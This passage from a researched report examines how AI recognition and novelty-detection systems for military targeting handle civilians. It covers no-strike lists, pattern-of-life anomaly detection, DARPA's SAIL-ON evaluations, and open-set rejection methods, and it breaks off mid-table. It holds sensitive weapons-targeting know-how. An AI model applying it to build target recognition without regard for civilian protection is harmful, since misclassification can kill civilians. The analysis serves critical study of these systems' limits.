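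No-strike lists mainly help with buildings. They can protect a school that looks like a barracks, because they identify sites by location instead of appearance. They can also account for a change in a building's use if someone updates them. An analyst's note about a new school protects it only if the note reaches the list the targeting staff use. A fixed list of places does little to protect a civilian pickup truck, which may be somewhere else an hour later.

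No-strike lists can also lead to a closed-world error. A school may be missing from a list only because nobody has recorded it, but software that treats every unlisted building as open to attack would still permit a strike on it. International law instead presumes that an object is civilian when its status is in doubt.

Some experts go further and argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI. According to Kramer, they reason that such weapons can make decisions before they strike, while an ordinary shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit. The argument is strongest for software that can only call off an attack. If a missile on its way to a listed military site could recognise a playground and turn away, its mistakes might cancel some strikes the attacker wanted, but would not add new targets. Such software could help when a civilian object resembles a military one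 or when a site's use has visibly changed. But it would not spare a pickup carrying flour if the target list included pickups of that model.

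## Unprecedented civilian activity and the detection of new situations

When soldiers and civilians drive the same model of pickup, an analyst can still try to tell them apart by where the truck goes and what its driver does. Software can do part of this work through pattern-of-life analysis, which learns how people normally move through an area and flags unusual movement. This works best where people follow regular routines, which war disrupts.

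### Learning what is normal

A simple system detects moving objects in successive images and links the detections that seem to belong to the same object. This gives a track for each vehicle, which is a list of positions and times. The system then reduces each track to a few measurements, such as speed, route, time of day, length of stops and distance to the next vehicle. It estimates how common each combination of measurements is from several weeks of tracks. It flags a new track x if the track's probability under normal conditions, p(x | normal), falls below a threshold.

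Suppose an average of four vehicles use a country road between two and three in the morning. If they arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here 2. Seven vehicles in one night is 1.5 standard deviations above the average and counts as normal. Forty is 18 standard deviations above it, so the software flags that night. Instead of counting vehicles, the software can use a neural network, for example to predict where each vehicle will be a minute later, and measure the error. But a flag still means only that the training data contained little or nothing similar. The 40 vehicles could be a tank company's supply trucks, a wedding party or villagers leaving because they have heard the front is approaching.

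Software can also match behaviour to patterns already labelled hostile. SIPRI describes decision-support systems that do this with the habits of suspects. Like a closed-set classifier, such a system may match an unfamiliar civilian activity to the most similar hostile pattern.

### Why unusual does not mean hostile

An unusual act is evidence of a military purpose only if soldiers are more likely to do it than civilians are. One can measure this with the likelihood ratio,

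p(act | military) / p(act | civilian).

Suppose 60 per cent of military vehicles near a front drive at night without headlights, but only one civilian vehicle in 1,000 does so in peacetime. Military vehicles are then 600 times as likely to be dark, so a dark vehicle is probably worth investigating. Once civilians fear air attacks, half of them may switch off their headlights too. That ratio then falls to 1.2, and the missing headlights are almost worthless as evidence. A model trained before the war would still treat a dark civilian car as a one-in-a-thousand event.

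Other wartime activities can mislead software in the same way. An evacuation can look like a military convoy, and a crowd around an aid truck can look like troops collecting supplies. People salvaging metal from wrecks handle military equipment, and someone digging for scrap beside a road may look like someone burying a mine. Some resemblance is to be expected, because soldiers and civilians in the same place face many of the same dangers and shortages.

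Retraining on wartime data helps with activities that last. If people queue at the same aid point every morning, a model retrained on the previous two weeks of data will soon classify the queue as normal. But a town may evacuate only once, leaving no earlier evacuation to train on. Retraining can also make military movements harder to detect, because once a model classifies dark columns of cars as normal, an army can move its own trucks the same way without triggering a flag.

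Slides for VPLOW, a computer vision workshop on perception in open worlds, list new activities and interactions as significant sources of confusion, alongside new object classes.

People make this kind of mistake without any software. On 14 April 1999, during the air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO aircraft bombed Kosovo Albanian refugees near Djakovica. The Los Angeles Times' *Searching for Answers in a Tragedy* reported up to 82 deaths and quoted survivors who described jets returning to bomb again as tractors and horses pulled wagonloads of people away. A reporter for The Independent saw abandoned tractors, lorries and trailers along the road for miles. NATO's spokesman said the pilot had thought he was attacking a military convoy, according to OHR's *SRT News Summary, 15 April 1999*, a digest of Bosnian Serb broadcasts. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings*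 concluded that NATO had failed to take necessary precautions. A model of Kosovo's peacetime traffic would presumably have been right to flag a column like this as abnormal, but the flag might well have strengthened the pilot's belief that the column was military.

### Eight levels of novelty

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), a paper written mainly by US Navy researchers, uses the same air campaign as an example of novelty. It lists three surprises for NATO. Serbian troops were more determined and better equipped than expected. Serbian air defences forced pilots to fly higher, which made targets harder to locate. Serbian missile crews unexpectedly controlled their radar emissions. All three surprises concern the enemy, and the list does not include the refugee columns.

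The paper was part of Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a DARPA research programme that ran from 2019 to 2023. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, AI systems adapt poorly to the changing conditions troops face, such as an adversary's surprise actions, the weather and unfamiliar terrain. A working group in the programme sorted novelty into eight levels.

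Chadwick and colleagues illustrate the levels with Scenario Zero, a simulated mission in which an AI agent controls a fighter jet. The jet must destroy an ammunition store while evading two surface-to-air missile launchers. The table paraphrases their definitions and examples and adds hypothetical civilian examples.

| Level | What is new | Example in Scenario Zero | Hypothetical civilian example |
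|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A thing without goals of its own | A civilian town that the jet must not hit | A home-made passenger trailer behind a tractor |
| Agents | Somebody or something with goals | A launcher with a longer missile range | Volunteers who evacuate the wounded in armoured vans |
| Actions | What an agent does | A launcher that starts to move | Drivers who switch off their headlights |
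| Relations | A fixed relationship between entities | A launcher placed closer to a protected site | Families camping beside a military depot |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | A compromised sensor that sends the jet false data | Separate cars that close up into a column |
| Rules | A constraint on everybody | A time limit on attacks | A fuel ban that forces a town to use horse carts |
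| Goals | What an agent is trying to achieve | A launcher that hunts the jet instead of guarding the store | Commuters who drive to the border instead of to work |
| Events | Changes that no agent directly caused | An enemy fighter that appears partway through | A flood that pushes traffic onto farm tracks |

The final version, in *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), calls the sixth level "environment" instead of "rules". Novelties at higher levels are not necessarily harder to detect, and some novelties fit more than one level. A recogniser that can reject unknown objects addresses only the first level and perhaps part of the second, since Chadwick and colleagues count missile launchers as agents. It would not flag the families who leave a besieged town in a dark column, because the novelty lies in their actions, interactions and goals.

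Civilians barely appear in Scenario Zero. Towns and embassies are "no-fire" objects, which belong to a category the paper defines as things that block or impede the agent's mission. None of the paper's examples involves civilians who move or change their behaviour. An agent could therefore handle every example at all eight levels without encountering unfamiliar civilian activity.

### Detecting, characterising and accommodating a change

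SAIL-ON required an agent to detect that something in its environment was new, characterise the change, and accommodate it by recovering its performance. The agent had to do this quickly and by itself, unlike Ukraine's recognition models, which developers retrain with new footage.

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent for the board game Monopoly that predicts what the board should look like after each move and compares this with what it observes. For example, when a player with $500 pays a $50 fine to leave jail, the agent expects the player to have $450 left. If it observes $477 instead, it detects that something has changed. To characterise the change, the agent tries every fine from $1 to $500 and keeps the one that explains the observation, which is $23. It accommodates the change by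 planning its next moves with the new fine.

DARPA separated the ten teams that designed agents from the six that evaluated them so that the novelties would be unexpected. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the Monopoly platform, which keeps agent development separate from the simulator for the same reason. Developers who write their own test know what it contains, so an agent may do well on it and still fail elsewhere.

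Each trial began with normal games. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduced a novelty, which remained for the rest of the trial. A trial counted as correctly detected if the agent reported a novelty after this point and not before. Evaluators also measured the agent's novelty reaction performance,

NRP = (agent's performance after the novelty) / (baseline's performance before it),

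where the baseline is a good agent that makes no attempt to handle novelty. In Thai and colleagues' evaluation the baseline won 65 per cent of its games, so an agent that won 52 per cent after the novelty would have an NRP of 80 per cent.

### What the Monopoly evaluations found

The evaluators tested several teams' agents in 2021. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the agent that did best on most measures. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three programmed opponents. Class novelties added new kinds of property or action, attribute novelties changed values such as rents, and representation novelties changed the positions of properties or their colour groups. "Best competitor" is the best result from any other team. All figures are percentages.

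| Novelty | Trials correctly detected | Best competitor | Games won | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Class, medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Class, hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
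| Representation, easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Representation, medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| Representation, hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

The agent was best at detecting changed attributes, probably because it stored an expected value for many of them, including rents and the odds of each dice roll. It could compare a changed rent with the number it had stored, but it may have had no such number for a new kind of action.

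Detection and winning were only loosely connected. With hard representation novelties, the agent made a correct detection in 32 per cent of trials but won 81.6 per cent of its games, more than it won without novelty. With hard class novelties, it made correct detections twice as often as the best competitor but won fewer games. Holder and colleagues draw the same lesson from the whole programme, in which some agents coped with a novelty they had not detected because their way of playing did not depend on what had changed.

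That is fine in Monopoly, where only the agent's own result counts, but it is much less reassuring in a weapon. A measure like the win rate would count a missile strike as a success if it destroyed a military truck, even if the missile had not detected that refugees had joined the road.

Thai and colleagues, who include several members of the same group, later reported much better detection. The evaluators tested the team's agent on more than 60 hidden novelties in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. It detected all the action and interaction novelties, with no false alarms. It detected 100 per cent of relation novelties at the easy and medium levels and 80 per cent at the hard level. The categories differ from those of 2021, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but this is a strong result for Monopoly. The detection rates do not show how many games the agent needed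 before it detected each novelty.

The misses occurred because some novelties can be detected only when the agent takes a particular action. One rule, for example, affected only a player who owned all the green properties, which are expensive, and the agent might never acquire them in a tournament. Similarly, a surveillance drone could miss the difference between an aid point and a supply depot if it never flew low enough to see who was collecting the sacks.

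A more serious gap for civilian life is that the agent did not model its opponents' behaviour, so it could not directly detect a change in their strategy. Thai and colleagues consider predicting other agents' behaviour the biggest area for improvement. A system that watches a street has to predict the behaviour of people, most of whom are not its opponents.

### Aircraft against a longer-range missile

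In Scenario Zero, the agent can destroy the ammunition store as long as the missiles have the range the agent was designed for. When the range increases, the launchers shoot down the jet. The agent does not detect the change, so it sends more aircraft on the same mission and loses them too. Chadwick and colleagues want an agent that detects the longer range and plans a new route.

Their scoring gives some credit for abstention. A successful mission scores 1, a failed one 0, and an aborted one with no friendly losses 0.5. If p is the probability that an attack succeeds, attacking has an expected score of p, so an agent that maximises its score should attack whenever p is above 50 per cent. The score counts friendly casualties but not civilian ones. If a failed attack meant killing civilians and scored −4, the expected score would be

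p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

and the agent should attack only if p was above 90 per cent. How cautious an agent should be therefore depends heavily on the penalties its designers choose, even if its ability to detect novelty stays the same.

Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues tested an adaptive agent called HYDRA on a similar mission in 2024 (*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*). After each battle, HYDRA compares the expected outcome with the actual one. If the difference exceeds a threshold, HYDRA changes one part of its model at a time and looks for the smallest change that explains what happened. For instance, after losing an aircraft, it might try increasing the missile range on its map by one grid cell, then plan a route outside the new range.

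The baseline was the same agent without this ability. The table shows the results, in per cent, from the more realistic of two simulators after the novelty appeared.

| Novelty | Target destroyed, baseline | Target destroyed, HYDRA | Aircraft survival, baseline | Aircraft survival, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer missile range | 0 | 9 | 0 | 64 |
| Harder target to destroy | 0 | 64 | 100 | 93 |
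| Severe weather | 0 | 71 | 100 | 100 |

HYDRA saved many aircraft from the longer-range missile but rarely destroyed the target. In the simpler simulator it destroyed the target every time, but only 50 per cent of aircraft survived. In the realistic simulator, its false-alarm rate was 22 per cent in the missile-range test and 17 per cent in the hardened-target test. Chao and colleagues explain that their model did not yet cover all the simulator's normal variation, so HYDRA sometimes flagged ordinary bad luck as novelty.

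The test that comes closest to protecting civilians placed a no-fire object near the target. After the object appeared, the baseline destroyed it 100 per cent of the time and HYDRA 5 per cent, which corresponds to one destroyed object in a campaign of 20 battles. HYDRA aborted later missions against that target, but only after it had destroyed the object and learned about it from a simulated news report. In a real war, if the object were an occupied building, the people inside would be killed before the agent adapted.

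The researchers chose by hand which parts of its model HYDRA could change to explain an event, because searching every variable would take too long. These were areas of bad weather, no-fly zones, the presence of a no-fire object near a target, the range of enemy missiles and how much damage an enemy could survive. When a new enemy fighter shot down its aircraft, HYDRA often increased the missile range in its model. The aircraft then avoided the area and happened to avoid the fighter as well. This wrong explanation was harmless, but another might not be. The closed-world assumption now applies to the possible explanations instead of the objects, and those explanations do not include an evacuation.

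HYDRA also adapts only between battles, and Chao and colleagues leave adaptation during a mission to future work. Computing time may not be the main obstacle, since HYDRA took between 7 and 74 seconds to repair its model in the simpler simulator.

### The end of the programme and its military use

By the end of SAIL-ON, each agent had to handle all eight levels in three domains and the military one. In their closing account, published in 2025, Holder and colleagues give lessons instead of a table of final scores. They report that characterising a novelty did not significantly help agents adapt to it, and that nobody has a clear way to predict how difficult a task will be. They still consider it essential to hide the novelties, though doing so made the results harder for outside reviewers to verify.

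*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested people and software agents in another of the programme's domains, the video game Angry Birds. It applied eight novelties, one for each level, to five kinds of physical task. Human players performed far better than the 11 agents, and the agents that could adapt usually took longer than people to do so. The comparison is three years old and does not include today's much more capable AI models, so it is weak evidence about what current software can do.

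The programme was meant to lead to a military demonstration in a selected defence domain, according to DOT&E's *SAIL-ON*, a project summary from the Pentagon's test and evaluation office. The simulated air missions seem to have filled this role. Neither DARPA nor Holder and colleagues name a fielded system that uses the agents. Armed forces may have adopted some of the methods without announcing it, but SAIL-ON was also fairly basic research. In USC Information Sciences Institute's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty*, Kejriwal, one of the Monopoly evaluators, says the project was laying a foundation for future AI because "there is no science of novelty".

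### From a board game to a street

The Monopoly agent can detect a changed fine because it can calculate exactly how much money the player should have. A difference of $27 proves that something has changed. A system that monitors a street has no exact value to compare against, because cars arrive late, cameras lose track of them behind trees, and people change their minds.

*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a planning system for underwater robots that researchers developed in simulation. The simulation assumed that any change in the sensor readings reflected a meaningful change in the world. In the open sea, where readings vary constantly, such a system tends to report endless discrepancies and keep replanning, so the robot may freeze or drift off course. The researchers got the robot to work in open water by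 grouping similar readings so that the planner treated them as the same state. In a system that monitors a street, the same remedy would reduce false alarms but could also hide small signs of a new activity, such as a few families loading mattresses onto cars.

Agents in games can also try a move, observe the result and play again, and the novelty stays in place for the remaining games. Even the programme's measure of an agent's initial reaction averages its results over the first 10 per cent of games after the novelty appears. A weapon must not fire on a column of vehicles to find out what it is, and it may encounter such a column only once. It could still gather information in harmless ways, for instance by waiting or by having another drone observe from a different angle.

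Activity recognition, one of SAIL-ON's perceptual tasks, resembles watching a street more than Monopoly does. Holder and colleagues note that agents in perceptual tasks cannot learn by acting and need outside feedback, such as correct labels for some of the new images. To provide such labels on a battlefield, someone would have to find out what the people in the video were doing, which could take longer than the activity itself.

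Software can adapt to some large changes in civilian movement. In Holder and colleagues' special issue, Wang and colleagues present a model that forecasts how people use public transport and shared rides. It adapts to unexpected changes in the transport network and outperformed earlier methods on real data. Epidemics and natural disasters can cause such changes, and they disrupt daily life in some of the ways war does. But forecasting a whole population's movements from transport records is very different from deciding whether one column of cars is military.

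SAIL-ON's testing method is probably the part that carries over best. Evaluators could collect aerial video of evacuations, aid queues and salvage, and hide it from the developers of a surveillance system. They would also need hidden video of similar-looking military activities. Otherwise a system could pass by treating everything unusual as civilian, just as it could pass a test with only hostile surprises by treating everything unusual as a threat.

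## How open-set recognition lets a classifier answer "unknown"

Much of the research on novelty concerns objects of a type the recogniser has never seen, a simpler problem than a new kind of activity such as an evacuation column. In open-set recognition, a classifier names objects from the classes it was trained on and labels anything else "unknown". Lincoln Laboratory's 1995 template matcher did this by rejecting any object whose best match exceeded a maximum error, which works because a perfect match always has an error of zero. A neural network's scores have no such fixed reference point, so researchers have looked for other signs that an object is unfamiliar.

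### Open-space risk

A closed-set classifier usually divides the whole feature space among its known classes, including regions far from any training example. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition by measuring how much of this empty territory a classifier claims. They call the measure open-space risk,

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

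Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier answers "tank" and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, far from the training examples, and S is a large region that contains both O and the examples. The risk is therefore the share of the space labeled "tank" that lies far from any known tank.

For example, a classifier might measure only length. Its training tanks are 6 to 8 metres long, and any length from 5 to 9 metres counts as close to them. If it learned to separate tanks from motorcycles, it may call everything longer than 5 metres a tank. Up to a length of 25 metres, that label covers a range of 20 metres. The 16 metres beyond 9 metres are open space, so the risk is 80 per cent. An upper limit of 10 metres shrinks the range to 5 metres, of which only the metre between 9 and 10 metres is open space, and the risk falls to 20 per cent. Scheirer and colleagues' own method, the 1-vs-set machine, works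 much like this, adding a second boundary to the one an ordinary classifier learns.

A classifier could bring the risk close to zero by accepting only near-copies of its training images, but it would then reject most real tanks. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f),

where R_E measures the errors on the training data and λ sets how much those errors count. Lincoln's engineers faced the same trade-off when a lower maximum error would have rejected more HMMWVs and also more T72s with fuel drums.

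Open-space risk measures volume in the feature space rather than the number of unknown vehicles a classifier would accept. Scheirer and colleagues treat all labels as equally likely in open space because there is no better information about it. But many of the objects that matter most, such as decoys and light military vehicles, probably lie close to the known tanks in feature space, so a classifier with a low open-space risk could still accept most of them as tanks.

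### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how incomplete a library is. If a recogniser has to identify every class it was trained on, their formula becomes

openness = 1 − √(2T / (T + N)),

where T is the number of known classes and N is the number it meets in use, including the known ones. A recogniser that meets only known classes has an openness of zero.

A typical benchmark trains on seven of ten classes, which gives an openness of about 9 per cent. A library of ten vehicle types in a region with 100 has an openness of about 57 per cent. The second case is probably closer to a real battlefield, since ATRNet-STAR alone contains 40 civilian types. Scheirer and colleagues expect openness to approach 100 per cent in almost any unconstrained setting.

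Some researchers use 1 − √(T/N) instead, which gives larger values.

| Known types | Types met in use | Openness, 2013 formula | Openness, 1 − √(T/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 10 | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 8 | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 57.4% | 68.4% |

*SphOR* (2025), a paper on a newer rejection method, lists an openness of 22.5 per cent for a benchmark with six known classes out of ten. This fits the second formula, whereas the first would give 13.4 per cent. Openness figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Neither formula accounts for how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones, so adding three unknown kinds of house to a test gives the same openness as adding three unknown kinds of tank.

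### Thresholds on the network's scores

The simplest way to add an "unknown" answer is to set a minimum confidence. The classifier computes its softmax probabilities and answers "unknown" if the highest one is below the minimum. According to *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), this is the most popular method, and developers often set the minimum to the lowest confidence on known examples. One badly blurred tank in the data could then lower the minimum for every other object.

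Softmax discards the overall level of the scores, so two other rules use the scores themselves. One rejects an object if its highest score is too low. The other computes an energy,

E = −log Σ exp(z(k)),

where z(k) is the score of class k, and rejects the object if the energy is too high. The table applies all three to a library of three tanks.

| Scores for the three tanks | Highest probability | Highest score | Energy |
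|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 8, 7 | 97.6% | 12 | −12.0 |
| 2, −2, −3 | 97.6% | 2 | −2.0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 2 | −2.4 |

A minimum confidence of 90 per cent rejects only the last object. A minimum score of 5, or a maximum energy of −5, also rejects the second object, which resembles one tank more than the others but none of them closely. Both rules rely on unlisted vehicles getting lower scores than listed ones, which ordinary training does not require.

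Open-set classifiers may also reject known types of vehicles when they are far away. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSTARR* that smaller versions of an object often get lower scores. A distant tank could therefore score below a threshold that the developer set using close-up images.

### Distance to class centres

A second family of methods uses an object's position in the feature space instead of the scores. The software averages the features of each known class to find its centre, then rejects an object as unknown if it is too far from even the nearest centre. The recogniser for drone radio signals in Liu, Meer and colleagues' study works this way.

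The method works best if the network has learned to gather each class tightly around its centre. Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, tested two ways of training a network to do this. Plankton is a good test for rejection because underwater cameras photograph many similar species as well as bubbles and debris. One of the methods, Class Anchored Clustering, gives each class a fixed point in the feature space and penalises the network when an image lands far from the right point or close to a wrong one. It then computes a rejection score for each class k,

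g(k) = d(k) × (1 − s(k)), with s(k) = exp(−d(k)) / Σ exp(−d(j)),

where d(k) is the distance to the centre of class k. The object gets the name of the class with the lowest rejection score, unless that score exceeds a limit.

An object at distances 1, 7 and 8 from three centres has a lowest score of 0.003, and an object at distances 5, 5.5 and 6 has a lowest score of 2.5. With a limit of 1, the software correctly accepts the first and rejects the second. But an object at distances 20, 26 and 27 has a lowest score of only 0.07, so the software accepts it even though it is far from all three centres. This happens because s(k) depends only on differences between distances, just as softmax depends only on differences between scores. A separate limit on the distance itself would reject this object.

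The other method in the plankton study, ArcFace, stores a gallery of example images instead of a single centre for each class. It compares the new image's features u with the features v of each stored example by their cosine similarity,

u·v / (|u| |v|),

and takes the label of the most similar one. If no example is similar enough, the image is unknown. This is close to SAIP's search through its templates, except that a network has learned which differences matter.

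The developer must also choose between one limit for all classes and a separate limit for each. Kareinen and colleagues set each class's limit from the spread of its own scores, so classes with more varied scores get looser limits. This method requires no examples of unknown objects. Separate limits improved accuracy on average, but a carefully chosen single limit could do about as well.

Some methods give each class a reciprocal point, which represents everything outside that class. Training pushes images of a T72 away from the "not a T72" point, and an object that stays close to the reciprocal points of all the classes counts as unknown. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) combines this idea with information on how vehicles scatter radar waves. *NHPL* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses class prototypes, which are similar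 to class centres, to recognise ground targets from radar range profiles. A range profile records echo strength along the radar's line of sight, so it has one dimension, while a SAR image has two.

### OpenMax

OpenMax combines scores and distances, and was the foundational method for adding rejection to deep networks. Kareinen and colleagues describe its steps. The software first runs the training images through the network and averages the lists of scores from correctly classified images of each class. It measures how far each of these images lies from its class average and keeps only the largest distances, which show how unusual a real member of the class can be. To these it fits a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians often use for extreme values such as the highest flood in a year. The curve gives

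F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − a) / b)^c)

for distances d greater than a, and zero for smaller ones. The fit determines a, b and c. F(d) stays near 0 for ordinary members of the class and approaches 1 for objects farther away than almost any member.

In its simplest version, OpenMax uses F to move part of a new object's highest class score to an added class called "unknown". If the original score is z, that class keeps z(1 − F) and "unknown" gets zF. The full method also adjusts the scores of the next few classes, by smaller amounts. Softmax then converts all the scores into probabilities.

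Suppose a truck scores 6, 3 and 1 for three tanks. Softmax alone would give the first tank a probability of 95 per cent. The truck lies at a distance of 7 from that tank's average, and the fitted curve has a = 4, b = 2 and c = 2, so F is about 0.9. The first tank therefore keeps a score of 0.6 and "unknown" gets 5.4, which gives "unknown" a probability of 90 per cent. A real tank with the same scores at a distance of 5 would lose about a fifth of its top score and would still be labelled as the first tank, with a probability of 80 per cent.

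If the network places the truck close to the tank's average, F is near zero and OpenMax changes nothing. The result also depends on how many of the largest distances go into the fit. *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images* examines this choice and finds cases where OpenMax always misclassifies a particular known or unknown target. Its remedy accounts for how similar the known vehicles are to one another. An object that resembles both a T62 and a T72 gives less reason to suspect an unknown than one that resembles both a T72 and a bulldozer, because the two tanks look alike.

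### Reconstruction error and generated unknowns

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. If it has trained only on known vehicles, it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The software computes the mean squared error between the original and rebuilt images, as SAIP does between an image and a template, and rejects the object if the error is too large.

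C2AE uses an autoencoder to rebuild the image as each known class in turn and keeps the smallest error. A truck outside the known classes should then produce a large error whether it is rebuilt as a T62 or a T72. However, an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild armoured vehicles in general may also rebuild an unknown one quite well. It also cannot predict the random speckle in radar images, which adds error even for known vehicles.

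The remaining family gives the network examples of "unknown" to learn from. Real unknowns are by definition unavailable, so the software generates them. OSRCI and a variant of OpenMax do this with a generative network that produces artificial images. A cheaper way is to mix the features of two known vehicles,

h = m h(A) + (1 − m) h(B),

where m is a number between 0 and 1. A mixture of a tank and a truck is neither, so it can serve as a training example for an extra class. The network then has K + 1 possible answers instead of K and needs no separate threshold.

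How well this works depends on which examples the software generates. A mixture of known vehicles lies between them in the feature space, but a new vehicle may lie elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues warn that the generated examples may not represent real unknowns, and find that most recent work has moved to other methods for this reason.

### How researchers measure rejection

All these methods except the plain extra class produce a number and need a limit. The most common measure of their performance, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), doesn't depend on which limit is chosen. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known object gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. If three known tanks score 9, 7 and 4 and two unknown trucks score 6 and 2, the tank scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83 per cent.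 Guessing gives 50 per cent.

A weapon has to use one limit, so another common measure is the share of unknown objects that the recogniser accepts when its limit is set to accept 95 per cent of known objects. This false acceptance rate can differ greatly between recognisers with the same AUROC. *SASep* (2025), a paper on recognising three-dimensional shapes, uses both measures.

Suppose two recognisers both have an AUROC of 90 per cent. The first scores one in ten unknown vehicles above every known vehicle and the rest below every known vehicle, so when it accepts 95 per cent of known vehicles, it also accepts 10 per cent of unknown ones. The second scores one in ten known vehicles below every unknown vehicle and the rest above every unknown vehicle. To accept 95 per cent of known vehicles, it has to set its limit so low that it accepts every unknown one. Its user would do better to reject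 10 per cent of known vehicles, which would avoid false acceptances entirely. The first recogniser can't avoid them this way, because any limit high enough to reject the last tenth of unknown vehicles would also reject every known one.

Neither measure depends on whether the recogniser names known objects correctly. A system could have an AUROC of 100 per cent and still call every T62 a T72. *SmoothOperator* (2026), which deals with classes that look very similar, therefore reports the share of known objects that the recogniser accepts and names correctly when it falsely accepts 5 per cent of unknown ones. It also reports the open-set classification rate, which summarises the relationship between these two rates over all limits.

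Fixing the false acceptance rate makes more sense for a weapon than fixing the share of targets it accepts, because false acceptances could kill civilians. But a rate of 5 per cent is still high. In the earlier example of a district with 20 targets and 2,000 civilian vehicles, the classifier would accept 100 civilian vehicles as targets.

### Simple scores and newer methods on photographs

Researchers have compared these methods mainly on ordinary photographs. *SphOR* gives AUROC figures for many of the methods, all using the same small network. The table shows results from two of its tests, on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars and frogs, and TinyImageNet contains 200 kinds.

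| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, earlier result | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| OpenMax | 69.5 | 57.6 |
| C2AE (reconstruction) | 71.1 | 58.1 |
| OSRCI (generated unknowns) | 69.9 | 58.6 |
| ARPL (reciprocal points) | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| Highest score, later result | 93.6 | 83.0 |
| *SphOR*'s own method | 94.5 | 84.1 |

OpenMax, reconstruction and generated unknowns barely improved on the earlier result for using the highest score alone. The later result for that same rule beat all three by more than 20 percentage points, mainly because its network was better trained. Kareinen and colleagues cite Vaze and others' finding that networks that are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues likewise conclude that OpenMax was not much better than a good closed-set classifier.

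The choice of network can matter more than the choice of rule. *Open Horizons* (2025) applied four rules to three pretrained networks. AUROC ranged from 48 to 65 per cent with ResNet-50, an older design, and from 84 to 88 per cent with CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. One rule, which measures distance to class centres and allows for the spread of each feature, scored 48 per cent with ResNet-50, slightly worse than guessing, and 88 per cent with CLIP.

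Rabinowitz and colleagues then looked for information that the highest score leaves out. A class's score is a weighted sum of the features, so a feature with a weight near zero hardly affects it. For example, the score for "tank" might give a weight of 1 to the turret and gun-barrel features and 0 to the cargo-bed feature. A typical tank with values of 5, 4 and 0 for these features would score 9. A crane truck with values of 4, 4 and 8 would still score 8, because the cargo-bed value is multiplied by 0.

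The COSTARR method compares an object's original and weighted features with the class averages for each. In this example, the cosine similarity between the truck and the average tank is only 0.70, compared with 1 for a typical tank. COSTARR then multiplies a rescaled version of this similarity by the normalised score. For one class of photographs, the average highest score was 8.96 for real members and 8.14 for unknown objects that the network had assigned to it. COSTARR separated the two groups much better, with average scores of 0.65 and 0.37. It can be added to an existing network without retraining, and it improved on earlier methods in tests with 1,000 known classes. Those classes come from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, which differ greatly from military radar images.

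### Five known vehicles and three unknown ones

In 2022, Safaei and colleagues tested the rejection of unknown targets on DSIAC, a public collection of visible and thermal images. The images show a pickup, a sport vehicle and six Soviet-designed military vehicles, including the T72 tank, the BMP2 infantry fighting vehicle and the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun. The researchers chose five of the eight types at random as known, held out the other three as unknown, and averaged the results over three such splits.

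The held-out vehicles could therefore be quite similar to the known ones, as when the BTR70 was unknown and the BRDM2, also a wheeled armoured vehicle, was known, or as different as a pickup is from a tank. The averages do not separate these cases.

Their method adds a yes-or-no classifier for each known type. The main network picks a type, and the classifier for that type decides whether to accept the object. Let q(k) be the probability that the classifier for type k gives to "yes". In training, an image of type y adds the penalty

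−log q(y) − log(1 − q(r)),

where r is whichever wrong type currently has the highest probability. Each classifier thus learns mainly from the vehicles it finds hardest to exclude, instead of from many easy ones. In use, the software rejects an object if the chosen classifier's probability is below 0.9.

The table compares this method with two older ones. The "combined" rows pool the test images from all three ranges. Accuracy is the share of images given the correct answer, whether one of the five names or "unknown". All figures are percentages.

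| Test | Highest softmax probability | OpenMax | Safaei and colleagues |
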